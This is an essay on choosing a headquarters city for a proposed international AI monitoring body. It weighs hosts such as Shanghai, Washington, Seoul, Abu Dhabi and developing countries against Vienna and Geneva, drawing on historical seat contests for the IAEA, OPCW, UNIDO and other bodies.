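The United States would be the most powerful host for an international AI body, but its government does not seem to want to host one. At the UN in September 2025, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralized control and global governance of AI by international bodies. The standards forum that Sam Altman suggested to the G7 comes closest to an American-led alternative, but nobody has publicly proposed a city for it. A later administration could take a different view, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did in 1956, when governments were planning the IAEA and it wanted the agency based in the United States.

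South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are more plausible bidders, though neither appears to have offered to host the AI monitoring body. South Korea promoted a regional AI centre at the Asia-Pacific summit in 2025. Its companies make much of the advanced memory that AI chips need, so its cooperation would be valuable in any scheme for tracking hardware, wherever the inspectors were based.

The Emirates' plans for the 2028 summit and their pursuit of Geneva's agencies suggest that they have a clearer interest in hosting. Abu Dhabi also has state-backed developers, plenty of money and a very large data-centre project with American companies, though the project's most advanced chips need American export licences. The Emirates could give the body computing power, but they could not bind the companies that matter most, which answer to the American or Chinese government. Both countries are rich,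 technically capable middle powers, so as hosts they would resemble Switzerland more than China.

### A host that would also be monitored

The main difficulty with this view is that the best-equipped hosts are also the countries an AI monitoring body would most need to watch. Suppose the body sat in Shanghai and its staff concluded that a Chinese company had hidden a dangerous capability. The Chinese government, which would issue the staff's visas, police the city and pay a large part of the body's budget, would have an interest in a milder report. Delaying visas for replacement experts might be enough to get one, without any threats.

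The same would be true in San Francisco or Washington. The United States has refused entry to some people travelling to the UN in New York, despite its duties as host. Being near the companies under review would make hiring easier, but the body's local staff would come from those companies and many would expect to go back to them, which would make it harder for the body to stay independent.

Foreign companies would also object. An American developer would be reluctant to send its model files, or details of a serious flaw, to an office in Shanghai, and American export controls might forbid it. A Chinese developer would be similarly reluctant to send them to an office in California. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover more documents and data related to national security, so a headquarters agreement there would have to protect evaluators whose job was to collect such material.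 The host's rivals would struggle to believe even an honest finding that its models were safe.

A country can sometimes host a body that monitors it. OPCW inspectors visit Dutch chemical plants, and nobody seriously suggests moving the agency for that reason. But Dutch plants are a small part of a worldwide industry, and the Netherlands was never among the large holders of chemical weapons whose stocks the OPCW had to check. A closer comparison is the International Monetary Fund. Its founding treaty places the head office in the member country with the largest financial quota, which is the United States, and its staff review the American economy every year from Washington. That arrangement has lasted since the 1940s. Still, the Fund's economists cannot force a change of policy, and they work mostly with figures that the American government publishes anyway, whereas AI evaluators would be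 asking for secrets.

Supporters reply that the body would be irrelevant without the United States or China, and they would rather accept a biased host. If either country offered full access to its developers on condition that it got the headquarters, other governments would have to take the offer seriously.

But the reply shows only that the body needs these countries as members. A government's power over its companies comes from its own laws, wherever the body has its headquarters. American chemical plants admit OPCW inspectors from The Hague because the United States joined the treaty and passed a law to carry it out. The United States could require OpenAI to admit evaluators from Vienna in the same way. Giving a builder the seat is worthwhile only if it secures access that the builder would otherwise refuse, and so far neither power has offered such a bargain. Using the seat to win over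 one builder may also put off the other.

The body could also get the practical advantages without having its headquarters in a country that builds the technology. It could rent computing power or open a laboratory near the developers while its governing board met somewhere else.

### Whether Shanghai makes a rival body more likely

Some Chinese analysts already describe two camps. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarizes a Chinese research institute's comparison, in which one camp works through WAICO and open-source technology and the other through American export controls and small groups of allies. The comparison is partisan and leaves out the governments that signed Stubb and Støre's call. At least three countries, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, belong to both WAICO and that group of signatories.

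A second organization was likely in any case. WAICO has no verification role, so governments that want one have to build it elsewhere or persuade WAICO's members to add it. The G7 and EU countries are unlikely to try persuasion while they remain outside WAICO. The choice of Shanghai as its seat probably made them more reluctant to join, but a Chinese-designed organization in another city would have met much of the same suspicion. Magliveras adds that the EU has less need of WAICO's rules because it already has its own binding AI law.

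Rivalry is more likely over standards. If WAICO's members agree on one way to test or certify AI systems and Western governments agree on another, developers will face two sets of rules, and poorer countries may adopt the one that comes with the technology they can afford. SESEC asks whether WAICO's openness will bring real pluralism or, in practice, spread Chinese-led standards. The Business Times' commentary argues that the organization can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority.

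For verification, the bigger danger is that China treats Shanghai as its contribution and stays out of anything else. Some signs point against this. WAICO's agreement provides for cooperation with other organizations and convergence with the UN's work on AI, and in September China and the United States announced their own dialogue on AI. Beijing might also find it easier to accept a monitoring body in a third country because it already hosts one AI organization.

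China would probably find an American seat much harder to accept. If one agency were in Washington and another in Shanghai, they would look like one headquarters for each side, and each power could dismiss the other's findings as those of a rival. Because China has secured a seat of its own, it is harder for any other leading AI power to host the body meant to monitor them all.

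## The case for a developing country, and how votes on seats have gone

Even with the leading AI powers ruled out, there are options besides Vienna and Geneva. Some people want the AI monitoring body in a developing country, because rich Western states already host most organizations with worldwide membership. In *Location, Location, Location*, a political science working paper, Johnson (2015) counted 55 of these organizations as of 2000, of which nine countries in Western Europe and North America hosted 49. France and Switzerland had 11 each, and the United States had nine. The imbalance is probably a little smaller now, since a few newer organizations have gone elsewhere.

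### The argument from balance

A headquarters brings jobs and conference visitors, but supporters of a developing-country host care more about who takes part. Governments open missions in the host city, neighbouring countries can send delegates cheaply, and staff see firsthand how their rules work outside rich countries.

The argument is stronger for AI because countries that build no frontier models are still affected by them. Criminals can use a model to attack a hospital in Accra as easily as one in Chicago. Most of these countries are also unlikely to gain influence by building models themselves. Grigorian argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that high public debt leaves many of their governments with little to spend on an AI industry, though they can still adopt the technology.

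UN trade lawyers have dealt with the same question for a body that has nothing to do with AI. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) is setting up an advisory centre to help governments, with priority for poorer ones, when foreign investors bring claims against them. Its secretariat listed eight possible criteria for the seat in UNCITRAL's *Criteria to determine the location of the headquarters and regional offices*:

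- support from the host government, including money and premises
- a stable environment
- accessibility for members
- nearness to the places that hear investment disputes
- the geographic distribution of international organizations
- the ability to attract qualified staff
- the number of investment claims in the region
- cooperation with other organizations

Delegates asked the secretariat to drop the number of claims from its list of criteria. The revised list, in UNCITRAL's *The location of the headquarters of the Advisory Centre and regional offices*, also treats nearness to dispute venues as part of accessibility and adds affordability. In both papers the secretariat argued that a headquarters in a developing country "would ensure a better distribution of international organizations" and could help reduce global inequality.

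Distribution is therefore one criterion out of six, and delegates disagreed about how much weight each should have. Some of the other criteria favour rich hosts, which can pay for premises and offer foreign staff good schools and hospitals, while others can favour poorer hosts, where living costs are often lower and the centre would be nearer the governments it serves. The secretariat doubted that any one place would meet every criterion and suggested adding regional offices. By 7 April 2025, eight governments had expressed interest in hosting the headquarters or a regional office. France was the only rich Western country among them, and the others were Armenia, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Egypt, Ghana, Paraguay and Thailand.

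The argument about nearness applies only partly to AI. The advisory centre would serve poor countries, and its lawyers would need to meet them. AI inspectors would spend most of their time on companies in the United States and China, so an office in Accra or Asunción would bring them no closer to their work. The argument is stronger for setting standards and convening states, where a government's influence depends on having a representative present.

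A headquarters in one developing country does not help all of them. Nairobi is convenient for a delegate from Uganda, but a delegate from Bolivia might find Geneva easier to reach and probably already has a colleague there. Seats on the governing board, money for travel and fair recruitment rules could do more for most poor countries than the location of the headquarters. Supporters of a headquarters in a developing country can reply that they want those things too, and that rich countries have had decades to offer them at the bodies based in Geneva and Vienna.

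### Offers from Kazakhstan and South Korea

In July 2026 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office. *Tokayev Calls for Inclusive Global AI Governance* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that he also asked for fair treatment of countries that only consume AI. On 2 October he offered to host international dialogue on safe AI. According to Trend's *Kazakhstan proposes to host international dialogue on safe AI development*, he praised the voluntary agreement that President Trump and American technology executives had just signed, and said it could become the basis for a UN treaty. He planned to present Kazakhstan's own proposals at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

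Tokayev has now backed the Chinese organization, the American accord, and the call by Stubb and Støre. Few other leaders have backed all three, and it could help Kazakhstan as a host. But he has offered a place to talk and a branch office, which are much smaller commitments than a headquarters for inspectors.

South Korea's plan is more concrete. In March 2026 Prime Minister Kim Min-seok made it official policy to bring a "UN AI Hub" to the country and said he would visit the heads of UN agencies in the United States and Switzerland to discuss it, according to OhmyNews' *김민석 총리 "'UN AI 허브' 유치에 적극 나서겠다"*. By May nine international organizations supported the plan, including the ITU, the World Health Organization and the UN refugee agency, along with five development banks. 머니투데이's *"AI로 난제 해결" 정부, 9개 국제기구와 '글로벌 AI 허브' 공동성명* (2026) lists the hub's tasks as speeding up the use of AI in developing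 countries, drawing up technical standards and guidelines, and sharing data and models. In September Kim's successor, Han Seong-sook, promised to choose the site through "fair and transparent procedures", according to The Korea Times' *PM vows to make seamless preparations to launch Global AI Hub* (2026).

The hub would move some AI work out of Europe and North America, but South Korea is a rich country, and nobody has proposed that the hub should check frontier models. If the hub succeeds, the Korean government will have a building, a staff and working relations with nine agencies before an AI monitoring body exists, and it could then bid to host that body too.

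China can claim that WAICO's seat in Shanghai has already corrected the balance. It describes itself as a developing country, and most of WAICO's members are African or Asian. Governments that accept this claim may feel less need to insist on a second seat outside the West. Others will point out that Shanghai is the commercial centre of a leading AI power, so a seat there is unlikely to match a small African state's idea of fair distribution.

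### How Vienna beat Nairobi and Paris in 1966

Developing countries have often had good arguments for hosting an international body but struggled to win the vote. The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) was meant to help poor countries build industry, so those countries had an obvious claim to its headquarters. Eight governments offered to host it: Austria, France, Greece, India, Kenya, Peru, Trinidad and Tobago, and Turkey. India, Peru and Trinidad and Tobago later withdrew. Switzerland and the United States argued that Geneva and New York should be candidates automatically because they already hosted UN headquarters. With those two included, there were seven candidate cities.

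The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every UN member, had to choose the city. Its report, the UN General Assembly's *Activities in the Field of Industrial Development* (1966), sets out the voting procedure, which Lebanon had proposed. Delegates voted by secret ballot. The city with the fewest votes dropped out after the first ballot, and the bottom two dropped out after each of the next two ballots. A fourth ballot then decided between the last two cities. A city could win earlier only with more than half the votes.

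Paris led the first ballot, followed by Nairobi with 26 votes, Vienna with 24 and New York with 12. Athens came last and dropped out. Paris led again in the second ballot, but Vienna overtook Nairobi, and the committee eliminated Geneva and Istanbul. Vienna led the third ballot with 48 votes, followed by Paris and then Nairobi, while New York fell to two. With Nairobi and New York out, Vienna beat Paris by 72 votes to 47.

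Vienna's vote tripled over the four ballots, with 24 votes, a third of its final total, added in the last one. New York had only two supporters left by then, so most of the 24 probably came from states that had backed Nairobi. Those states may have preferred a small neutral country to France, which had only recently given up most of its African colonies. The ballot was secret, so nobody can be certain who switched or why.

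The result shows that developing countries do not always vote together for one of their own. They already made up most of the UN's membership in 1966 and could have given Nairobi the seat, but enough of them preferred another city, at least by the third ballot, to eliminate it.

### How Port of Spain lost its lead in 2015

The Arms Trade Treaty regulates the international trade in conventional weapons. Its members met in Cancún in August 2015 to choose a home for its secretariat. The candidates were Geneva, Vienna and Port of Spain, the capital of Trinidad and Tobago. The secretariat would start with only three people and grow to perhaps six. In *‘Walking the extra mile’*, a doctoral thesis on how cities attract international organizations, Groen (2022) found that the Swiss wanted the secretariat mainly for prestige.

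Of the treaty's 69 members, 67 voted. In the first secret ballot, a city needed two-thirds of the votes, or 45, to win outright. Port of Spain received 32, Geneva 21 and Vienna 14. Vienna dropped out, and the second ballot later that day required a simple majority of 34. Geneva won with 35, the sum of its own and Vienna's first-round votes. Groen thinks Port of Spain likely stayed at 32, as it would have if all 67 states voted again. If so, two more votes would have given it the seat.

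Swiss diplomats lobbied in the hours between the ballots. They stressed how many African countries already had missions in Geneva, and that 55 ambassadors there dealt with disarmament and met regularly. One person Groen interviewed recalled African delegates asking how they would even get to Port of Spain. This account comes from the winning side, which had reason to think well of its own campaign, but the problem was real. Port of Spain looked like the fairer choice, but it would have meant longer flights and perhaps another office for African governments with missions in Geneva.

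### Why a leader can lose

The city that leads the first ballot has the most first-choice votes but may not have a majority. Once the weakest candidates are out, their supporters choose again, and the winner is often the city that the most states can accept. In 2015, 35 of the 67 states voted for a European city in the first round but split between two of them. Port of Spain would have won with less than half the vote if the seat had gone to the first-round leader, but in the second ballot the European vote came together behind one city.

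South Korea had a similar experience in 2012, when governments chose a home for IPBES, the new international panel on biodiversity. Johnson reports that South Korea promised to pay more than half of the panel's annual operating budget and led every round of voting except the last, which Germany won.

These defeats do not show that elimination voting is unfair to developing countries. In 2015, more states preferred Geneva to Port of Spain in a direct choice between the two. But the number of cities dropped at each stage can change the outcome. If the UN committee in 1966 had gone straight to a run-off between the top two cities, Paris and Nairobi, Vienna would have been eliminated, two votes behind Nairobi. Lebanon's slower procedure gave Vienna time to gain votes from states whose first choice had been eliminated. In 2015 Vienna was eliminated first, so we don't know whether it could have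 beaten Geneva or Port of Spain in a two-way vote.

Delegates also switch their votes before their first choice is eliminated. In 1966, New York lost ten of its 12 votes while it was still in the contest, presumably because its supporters saw that it could not win and wanted to influence the choice among the others. A secret ballot makes switching easier, because a government can publicly promise its vote to a developing country and then vote for the city where its diplomats already live.

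A contest for the AI body between Vienna, Geneva and one strong candidate from Africa or Asia could look much like the vote in Cancún. Vienna and Geneva would compete for many of the same supporters in the first round, and whichever survived would need the other's votes. The third candidate would do best under a rule that rewarded the early leader, or in a direct contest with a European city that many states disliked. Each bidder therefore has a reason to argue about the voting procedure before the vote.

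### How Nairobi and Songdo won

Kenya won a UN headquarters six years after losing the contest to host UNIDO. In December 1972 the General Assembly decided to put the secretariat of the new UN Environment Programme in a developing country, and named Nairobi in the same resolution. Supporters had noted that the headquarters of the UN and its specialized agencies were all in North America and Western Europe. Linking Nairobi to fair distribution made a vote against the city look like a vote against that principle, and developing countries had enough votes to pass the resolution. They had also had enough votes in 1966, but a secret ballot among seven cities made it easier for them to split.

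Songdo, a new business district near Seoul, won the seat of the Green Climate Fund in October 2012 through a different process. The fund helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. Its board had only 24 voting members, half of them from developing countries. Six states applied: Germany, Mexico, Namibia, Poland, South Korea and Switzerland. A committee of board members graded each bid green, yellow or red on money, legal status, administrative support, immunities and local conditions. Germany, South Korea and Switzerland got green for everything. Mexico got one yellow, Namibia got two, and Poland got a red for immunities.

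The board then held five secret ballots in two and a half hours. Switzerland, the most experienced host, was eliminated first. Mexico, Poland and Namibia followed, and South Korea beat Germany in the last round, according to Groen. The board did not publish the vote totals, so it is impossible to tell who led at the start. Namibia outlasted Switzerland despite weaker grades, which suggests that board members cared about other things once a bid looked workable. Money was probably one of them, since South Korea had promised large contributions.

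South Korea counts as a developing country under the UN climate convention, but by 2012 it was a wealthy industrial state. Songdo's win shows that a city outside Europe and North America can beat European rivals when its government is rich, but it is weaker evidence that a city in Ghana or Paraguay could. A generous offer can also fail. In 2013 Qatar tried to move the UN's civil aviation agency from Montreal to Doha, offering to pay for a new building, its upkeep and staff relocation. It withdrew the bid after a long Canadian lobbying campaign.

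Governments can also avoid a decisive vote by dividing a body's offices among the candidates. Abu Dhabi won the headquarters of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009 after Germany and Austria withdrew. Bonn received the agency's technology centre and Vienna a liaison office. UNCITRAL's secretariat has encouraged governments interested in hosting its advisory centre to consider joint proposals. An AI body could likewise put its headquarters and its laboratory in different cities.

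Nairobi would be the strongest candidate in a developing country. It already has a UN headquarters with permanent missions, and Kenya signed both WAICO's agreement and the call by Stubb and Støre. Like Austria, Kenya would still have to show that it could attract AI specialists and protect company secrets.

### What helps a bid succeed

Groen looked for the causes of success by comparing eight bids from four European host cities between 1995 and 2015. For each city she chose one success and one failure:

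| City | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva | Arms Trade Treaty secretariat | Green Climate Fund |
| The Hague | International Criminal Court | UNICEF's private fundraising division |
| Vienna | Sustainable Energy for All | Arms Trade Treaty secretariat |
| Copenhagen | UN Office for Project Services | Sustainable Energy for All |

Groen held 175 interviews with 150 people and read more than 200 documents, including the bids. She found no link between good cooperation inside a campaign and its success, and bids that stuck closely to the host's existing policy on international organizations did worse. Both findings go against the general expectation among researchers in public administration that a campaign does better when ministries and city officials cooperate well and follow a consistent policy.

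The successful campaigns paid more attention to what the organization wanted. After losing the climate fund, Swiss officials shaped their next bid around the arms treaty's needs and left many details open for discussion. They also recruited a wide range of supporters, including NGOs and UN staff in Geneva. Copenhagen's bid for Sustainable Energy for All failed partly because the tax ministry refused to grant exemptions. Groen also found that a well-timed intervention by a prime minister or foreign minister could matter more than frequent meetings among officials.

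Her evidence is detailed but covers few decisions. Two contests appear twice, once for the winner and once for a loser, so the eight cases come from only six organizations. All four cities are in rich European countries with experience as hosts. Some coordination may be necessary to get that far, even if more doesn't help. A first-time bidder that could not get its tax and foreign ministries to agree would probably fail for that reason alone.

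Austria plans to finish its concept in 2027. Stocker's government has built its case on what Vienna already has and on its own priorities, such as rules for AI weapons, but Groen's results suggest it should first find out what the signatories, the two leading AI powers and the future staff need. A developing country could take some encouragement from these results, because finding out what an organization needs costs less than building it a new headquarters.

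### Whether states choose hosts they can trust

Small countries would have an advantage over powerful ones if governments wanted above all to protect organizations from their hosts. Wilfred Jenks, an official of the International Labour Organization, gave roughly this advice in 1945. He advised against seats in great powers and in national capitals, where a government has the means and the opportunity to interfere, and he favoured established democracies.

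Johnson compared this advice with where organizations ended up. Established democracies did host most of them, but three great powers, France, Britain and the United States, hosted 24 of the 55 global organizations in 2000. Johnson argues that governments want protection from other hosts but also hope to gain informal influence by hosting themselves. Weaker states may accept this to keep the powerful ones involved.

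The founding of the UN fits that account. Britain and France opposed placing the headquarters in any great power, but the Soviet Union, China and a majority of the other members supported placing it in the United States. A committee then asked for a site at least three hours' travel from Washington, to limit political interference. The UN settled in New York, under an agreement that keeps American law in force in the headquarters district unless the UN and the United States have agreed otherwise.

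Johnson's figures are preliminary and do not yet separate the effect of a country's power from that of its wealth, flight connections or political stability, any of which could explain why it hosts so many organizations. They also group the few organizations that carry out inspections with trade, cultural and scientific bodies. Governments may be more careful about the host when an organization's staff handle military or commercial secrets. The IAEA and the OPCW both went to small countries, but two cases are too few to establish a rule.

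## How Vienna won the IAEA

Austria had been fully independent for only a few months when its diplomats began campaigning to host the IAEA. American, British, French and Soviet troops had occupied the country since 1945 and left in 1955 under the State Treaty. That October parliament declared permanent neutrality, which the Soviet government had wanted in return for withdrawing. Austria joined the UN in December.

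Other governments did not yet know how neutral Austria would be. The Eisenhower administration reluctantly accepted its neutrality to end the occupation, according to Austria in USA's *Austrians as Cold War Mediators*. In 1955 the Americans turned down a Soviet proposal for a summit in Vienna between Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. Knoll and Röhrlich (2024), in *Neutral Austria as the Site of International Organizations*, explain that Washington did not want to raise the standing of Austria's neutrality or encourage other countries to copy it. British officials worried that Austria would drift away from the West towards the non-aligned countries.

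The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* calls the choice of Vienna under-examined. The best evidence is a few American government papers from the spring of 1956 and recent work by Röhrlich and other historians in Austria.

### Austria's campaign

Austrian diplomats started asking UN members for support in March 1956. The cabinet made the bid official only on 25 April, when it authorized Foreign Minister Leopold Figl to send the UN a formal invitation once he had checked the technical requirements and found premises. In *Das Vienna International Centre*, a master's thesis supervised by Röhrlich, Lebzelter (2024) suspects that ministers had decided earlier, partly because Figl had already set out the case on 21 April. She is probably right, since American officials dated the start of the campaign to March.

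Figl argued that hosting the agency would improve Austria's reputation as a neutral state. In July Chancellor Julius Raab told parliament that Austria had applied because the agency, like Austrian foreign policy, worked for a peaceful world. The two ambassadors who did most of the campaigning, Karl Gruber in Washington and Franz Matsch at the UN, also hoped to make Vienna attractive for conferences. Conflicts within his own party had forced Gruber out as foreign minister in 1953, and according to Lebzelter he hoped that winning the agency would revive his career at home.

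Money does not seem to have been the main motive at first, though the Austrian press took an interest in it once the decision looked safe. In September 1957 the newspaper *Kurier* estimated the cost of Austria's preparations at about 10 million schillings and the agency staff's spending at 50,000 to 100,000 schillings a day. At that rate, the spending would have equaled the cost in 100 to 200 days, although most of it would have gone to landlords and shops rather than the treasury.

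The campaigners had less to offer scientifically. Geneva had hosted the UN's big conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy in 1955, and CERN was building its laboratory there. Vienna had a specialist library on atomic energy, which the United States had donated in connection with the Geneva conference. The campaigners also pointed to Austria's scientific tradition, the low cost of living and Vienna's closeness to Eastern Europe.

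### What the Americans wanted first

Eisenhower had proposed the agency, so the Austrians considered American support essential. But his officials disagreed about where to put it. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, wanted it in the United States. On 30 March 1956 one of its commissioners, the chemist Willard Libby, learned that the State Department was considering possible locations and said the commission should hold out for New York City, according to the US Atomic Energy Commission's *Agenda Planning Session* (1956).

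The US Atomic Energy Commission took up the question a few days later. Its minutes record that an official named Hall recommended a headquarters in the United States, with Geneva as second choice. The commissioners agreed and asked for a letter telling the State Department that the agency should be in the United States. Their chairman, Lewis Strauss, would also have considered London or Brussels, according to Lebzelter.

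Apart from Geneva, all these places were in NATO countries. The Soviet government had joined the negotiations partly to keep the United States from dominating the peaceful uses of atomic energy worldwide, and it objected to an American seat. State Department officials feared that insisting on one could prevent the agency from being created. The commission had a strong technical interest in the seat, but the diplomats had to get the Soviet Union and dozens of other governments to agree.

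### The State Department's memorandum of May 1956

By May the United States had narrowed its choice to Vienna and Geneva. Gruber asked to see Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, but Dulles was about to leave Washington, so one of his deputies agreed to meet Gruber on 25 May. The State Department's European bureau briefed the deputy for the meeting in a memorandum, *Austrian Interest in Selection of Vienna as Permanent Site for IAEA*.

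The bureau reported that Vienna was "far in the lead". India and other Asian and African states supported it, as did the Soviet bloc and many Western European governments. The Latin Americans were apparently waiting to see what Washington wanted. Geneva was the only other city that governments had mentioned favourably, and the Soviet Union seemed willing to accept it too. The bureau acknowledged that Geneva had the better case on technical facilities, but it saw significant political reasons to support Vienna. It thought American opposition to Vienna would be very difficult to sustain and would probably fail.

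The officials then listed the arguments they expected from Gruber. He was likely to say that Austria was neutral only in military matters. It had just held national elections, and in April it had joined the Council of Europe, the Western European human-rights organization, despite complaints that a neutral country should not. They also expected him to say that the United States had put more than a billion dollars into Austria since the war, and that backing Vienna would show that the Americans still regarded Austria as part of the West. Opposing Vienna, he would argue, would bewilder the Austrians and let Soviet propagandists claim that the West had abandoned them.

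Gruber was also expected to argue that choosing Vienna would make the negotiations easier for the Americans. Most of the governments concerned already wanted Vienna, so agreeing would speed up the talks and let Washington save its disagreements with the Soviets and Indians for harder questions. He could add that Austria, unlike Switzerland, belonged to the UN, and that his government would provide whatever facilities the agency wanted.

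These were predictions of what an ambassador would say, so they do not prove what American officials believed. But the bureau considered many of the points valid and advised Dulles's deputy to tell Gruber so. It also warned that opposing Vienna would cause considerable political damage. The deputy was to promise only to discuss the matter with Dulles, because senior officials had expressed reservations about Vienna at an earlier meeting. In June the United States announced its support.

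The memorandum is partly advocacy. The European bureau, which was responsible for relations with Austria, gave Geneva's technical advantages half a sentence. Its prediction that American opposition would fail was a guess. The Latin American states made up about a quarter of the UN's members, and many of them might have followed Washington if it had backed Geneva. Still, the bureau's count of Vienna's supporters came partly from the American mission to the UN, and by the October vote nobody still openly opposed Vienna.

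### Why India and other developing countries mattered

Röhrlich's article *The Cold War, the developing world* helps explain why American diplomats took so much notice of India. During the negotiations, many developing countries warned against "atomic colonialism", meaning an agency that would preserve the advantages of states that already had nuclear technology. The uranium producers and the countries hoping for technical aid often opposed each other as blocs, while the Americans and Soviets sometimes got on surprisingly well.

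A headquarters in New York or Brussels would have strengthened those suspicions. Belgium still ruled the Congo, whose uranium had gone into the first American bombs. Austria had no overseas colonies or nuclear weapons, though neither did Switzerland. Gruber may also have had a personal advantage with the Indians, because as foreign minister in 1953 he had asked Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru to sound out Moscow about a neutral Austria.

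Austria also benefited when more states gained a say. Twelve governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union and India but not Austria, completed the main draft of the agency's statute in April 1956. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) explains that most other states took no direct part until a conference in New York that autumn. (Bechhoefer had helped negotiate the statute for the State Department.) At the conference, 82 states could speak and vote, and the Austrians had spent months talking to them.

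### From a recommendation to a decision

On 22 October 1956 the 82 states voted unanimously to propose Vienna, according to Lebzelter. Geneva, Copenhagen and Rio de Janeiro were also candidates. Denmark belonged to NATO, so the Soviet Union would probably have rejected Copenhagen. The Swiss campaigned hard for Geneva, and UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld preferred it because he wanted to keep UN organizations in as few places as possible.

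There was therefore some disagreement behind the unanimous vote. Geneva's supporters had little to gain from forcing a contest because both superpowers backed Vienna. Austria's diplomats had effectively won the IAEA before the conference opened, and Knoll and Röhrlich date the international consensus on Vienna to the summer of 1956. Ten years later, Austria needed four ballots to win UNIDO.

The vote was not final, and the Statute that 70 states signed on 26 October does not name Vienna. It provides only that the General Conference and the Board of Governors will meet at the agency's headquarters unless they decide otherwise. In an annex, the drafters told a Preparatory Commission of 18 states to recommend a permanent location to the first General Conference and propose terms for a headquarters agreement. The conference could have chosen another city, and the members could still move the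 agency without amending the Statute, whereas the OPCW's treaty names The Hague.

This arrangement left Austrian officials nervous for a year. The Hungarian uprising began the day after the vote on Vienna. Soviet troops crushed it in November, and about 180,000 Hungarians fled to Austria, which took them in. Ministers in Vienna feared that the Soviet government would see this as siding with the West and stop supporting Vienna as the seat. Matsch also worried about the Americans and kept asking whether they still backed Vienna. Lebzelter, citing the historian Oliver Rathkolb, writes that early in 1957 officials on both sides considered moving the first General Conference to Geneva.

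Neither superpower changed its position. The agency's provisional secretariat moved from New York to Vienna before the General Conference met, which made a late switch less likely. The Austrians lent the delegates a concert hall and the music academy next door, and one newspaper warned the city not to lose the agency for lack of hotel beds. The conference opened on 1 October 1957 and confirmed Vienna as the permanent seat. The American embassy had suggested Gruber for director-general because it thought the post should go to someone from a neutral country, but the delegates elected an American congressman, Sterling Cole. Cole and Figl signed the headquarters agreement that December, and the agency made its first headquarters in the Grand Hotel on Vienna's Ringstrasse.

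### What decided the contest

Vienna won the IAEA even though Geneva had the stronger technical case. Vienna only had to be good enough, which was easier because the agency's first tasks were to hold meetings, recruit staff and set up programmes. The agency did not yet have reactors or inspectors of its own.

Neutrality mattered more, but it cannot alone explain why Vienna beat Geneva. It ruled out the United States and made any NATO capital a poor prospect, which left two neutral cities, both acceptable to the Soviet Union. Knoll and Röhrlich similarly found that neutrality was one of several factors in Austria's record as a host in general, and that Austrians later gave it more weight than other governments had at the time.

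Vienna's advantage over Geneva came largely from how new Austria's neutrality was. Neutrality was a main reason the Soviet government first suggested Vienna. The Americans had worried in 1955 about making neutrality look attractive, but they changed their position because refusing Austria the seat when the Soviets were ready to grant it might weaken Austria's ties to the West. Each side could use the seat as a small way to encourage the kind of Austria it wanted. Switzerland had been neutral since 1815, and neither side had to compete for its loyalty.

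Austria's early campaign turned this advantage into votes. By the time the Atomic Energy Commission settled its position in April, Austrian diplomats were already collecting promises of support, and by late May the damage that opposing Austria would do had become an argument for accepting Vienna. The Toynbee Prize Foundation's review (2024) of Röhrlich's history of the agency describes the choice of Vienna as the result of careful negotiations between the great powers. That is true of the last stage, but the Americans were also considering the many smaller states that had already come out for Austria.

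Lebzelter also repeats Rathkolb's claim that Austria gained a decisive advantage over Geneva by being willing to recognize the United States as the only nuclear power. This is hard to believe. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and Austria could not have won Moscow's support by denying that the Soviet Union was a nuclear power.

Vienna and Geneva are competing again, this time to host the AI monitoring body, but Vienna has lost two of the advantages it had in 1956. Switzerland now belongs to the UN too, and no great power needs to worry about losing Austria, a settled member of the EU, to the other side. An early campaign is the easiest of Vienna's 1956 advantages to repeat.

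### Whether Austria wanted protection

Austrian politicians later presented the international agencies as a form of defence. When the Vienna International Centre, the UN's office complex, opened in 1979, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky said a large army would cost Austria more than the centre and bring it less. The reasoning was that the great powers would be less willing to attack, or to let others attack, a city full of their own diplomats and officials.

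Security was probably not a leading motive in 1956. Lebzelter found that Austrian politicians justified the IAEA bid by citing international cooperation and the country's standing, and that the security argument appeared only later. Knoll and Röhrlich conclude that politicians used the security argument mostly to win over voters, especially when building costs became controversial.

But diplomats could connect the agency with Austria's safety well before Kreisky became chancellor. The US State Department expected Gruber to argue, among other things, that a seat in Austria "might even help to preserve its independence". This is weak evidence of what the cabinet in Vienna thought, because American officials wrote those words in anticipation of a plea designed to appeal to Washington.

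By July 1959 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had asked Austria to host a planned organization for monitoring nuclear tests, and the government had agreed, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *A-TEST BAN BODY*. Kreisky, who had just become foreign minister, said publicly that hosting it would greatly increase Austria's security. The organization was not set up at the time, but the request shows how quickly Vienna's position had changed since 1956, when Austria had to persuade Washington to consider the city.

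Austria probably bid for the IAEA more for recognition than for protection. But early plans for the agency included a common stock of nuclear material, and American officials feared that storing it in Austria could give the Soviet Union a pretext to invade. The Austrian government answered that the agency could manage the material without keeping it at its headquarters.

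## How The Hague won the OPCW

On 19 June 1992 the governments negotiating the ban on chemical weapons chose The Hague as the seat of their inspection agency, the OPCW. The Hague beat Vienna and Geneva, which were both in neutral countries and already had large UN offices. The Netherlands was in NATO, and putting the IAEA in a NATO country in 1956 would probably have lost it Soviet support.

Van de Wijngaard's master's thesis at Leiden University, *Den Haag, stad van vrede en recht*, reconstructs the Dutch campaign from interviews and a chapter by Daniel Feakes and Ian Kenyon, the British diplomat who ran the OPCW's provisional secretariat from 1993. The campaigners she interviewed had all worked for the winning side and were recalling events from 20 years earlier.

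### How the Dutch bid began and nearly ended

The Dutch foreign minister, Hans van den Broek, told the UN General Assembly in June 1988 that his country wanted to host the organization. Iraqi forces had killed thousands of Kurds with gas at Halabja that March, which increased public support for a ban on chemical weapons, but nobody yet knew whether there would be a treaty. Austria presented a generous bid in February 1990. On 21 August, the Dutch ambassador Hendrik Wagenmakers presented a 24-page bid book to the Conference on Disarmament, the body of about 40 states negotiating the treaty in Geneva.

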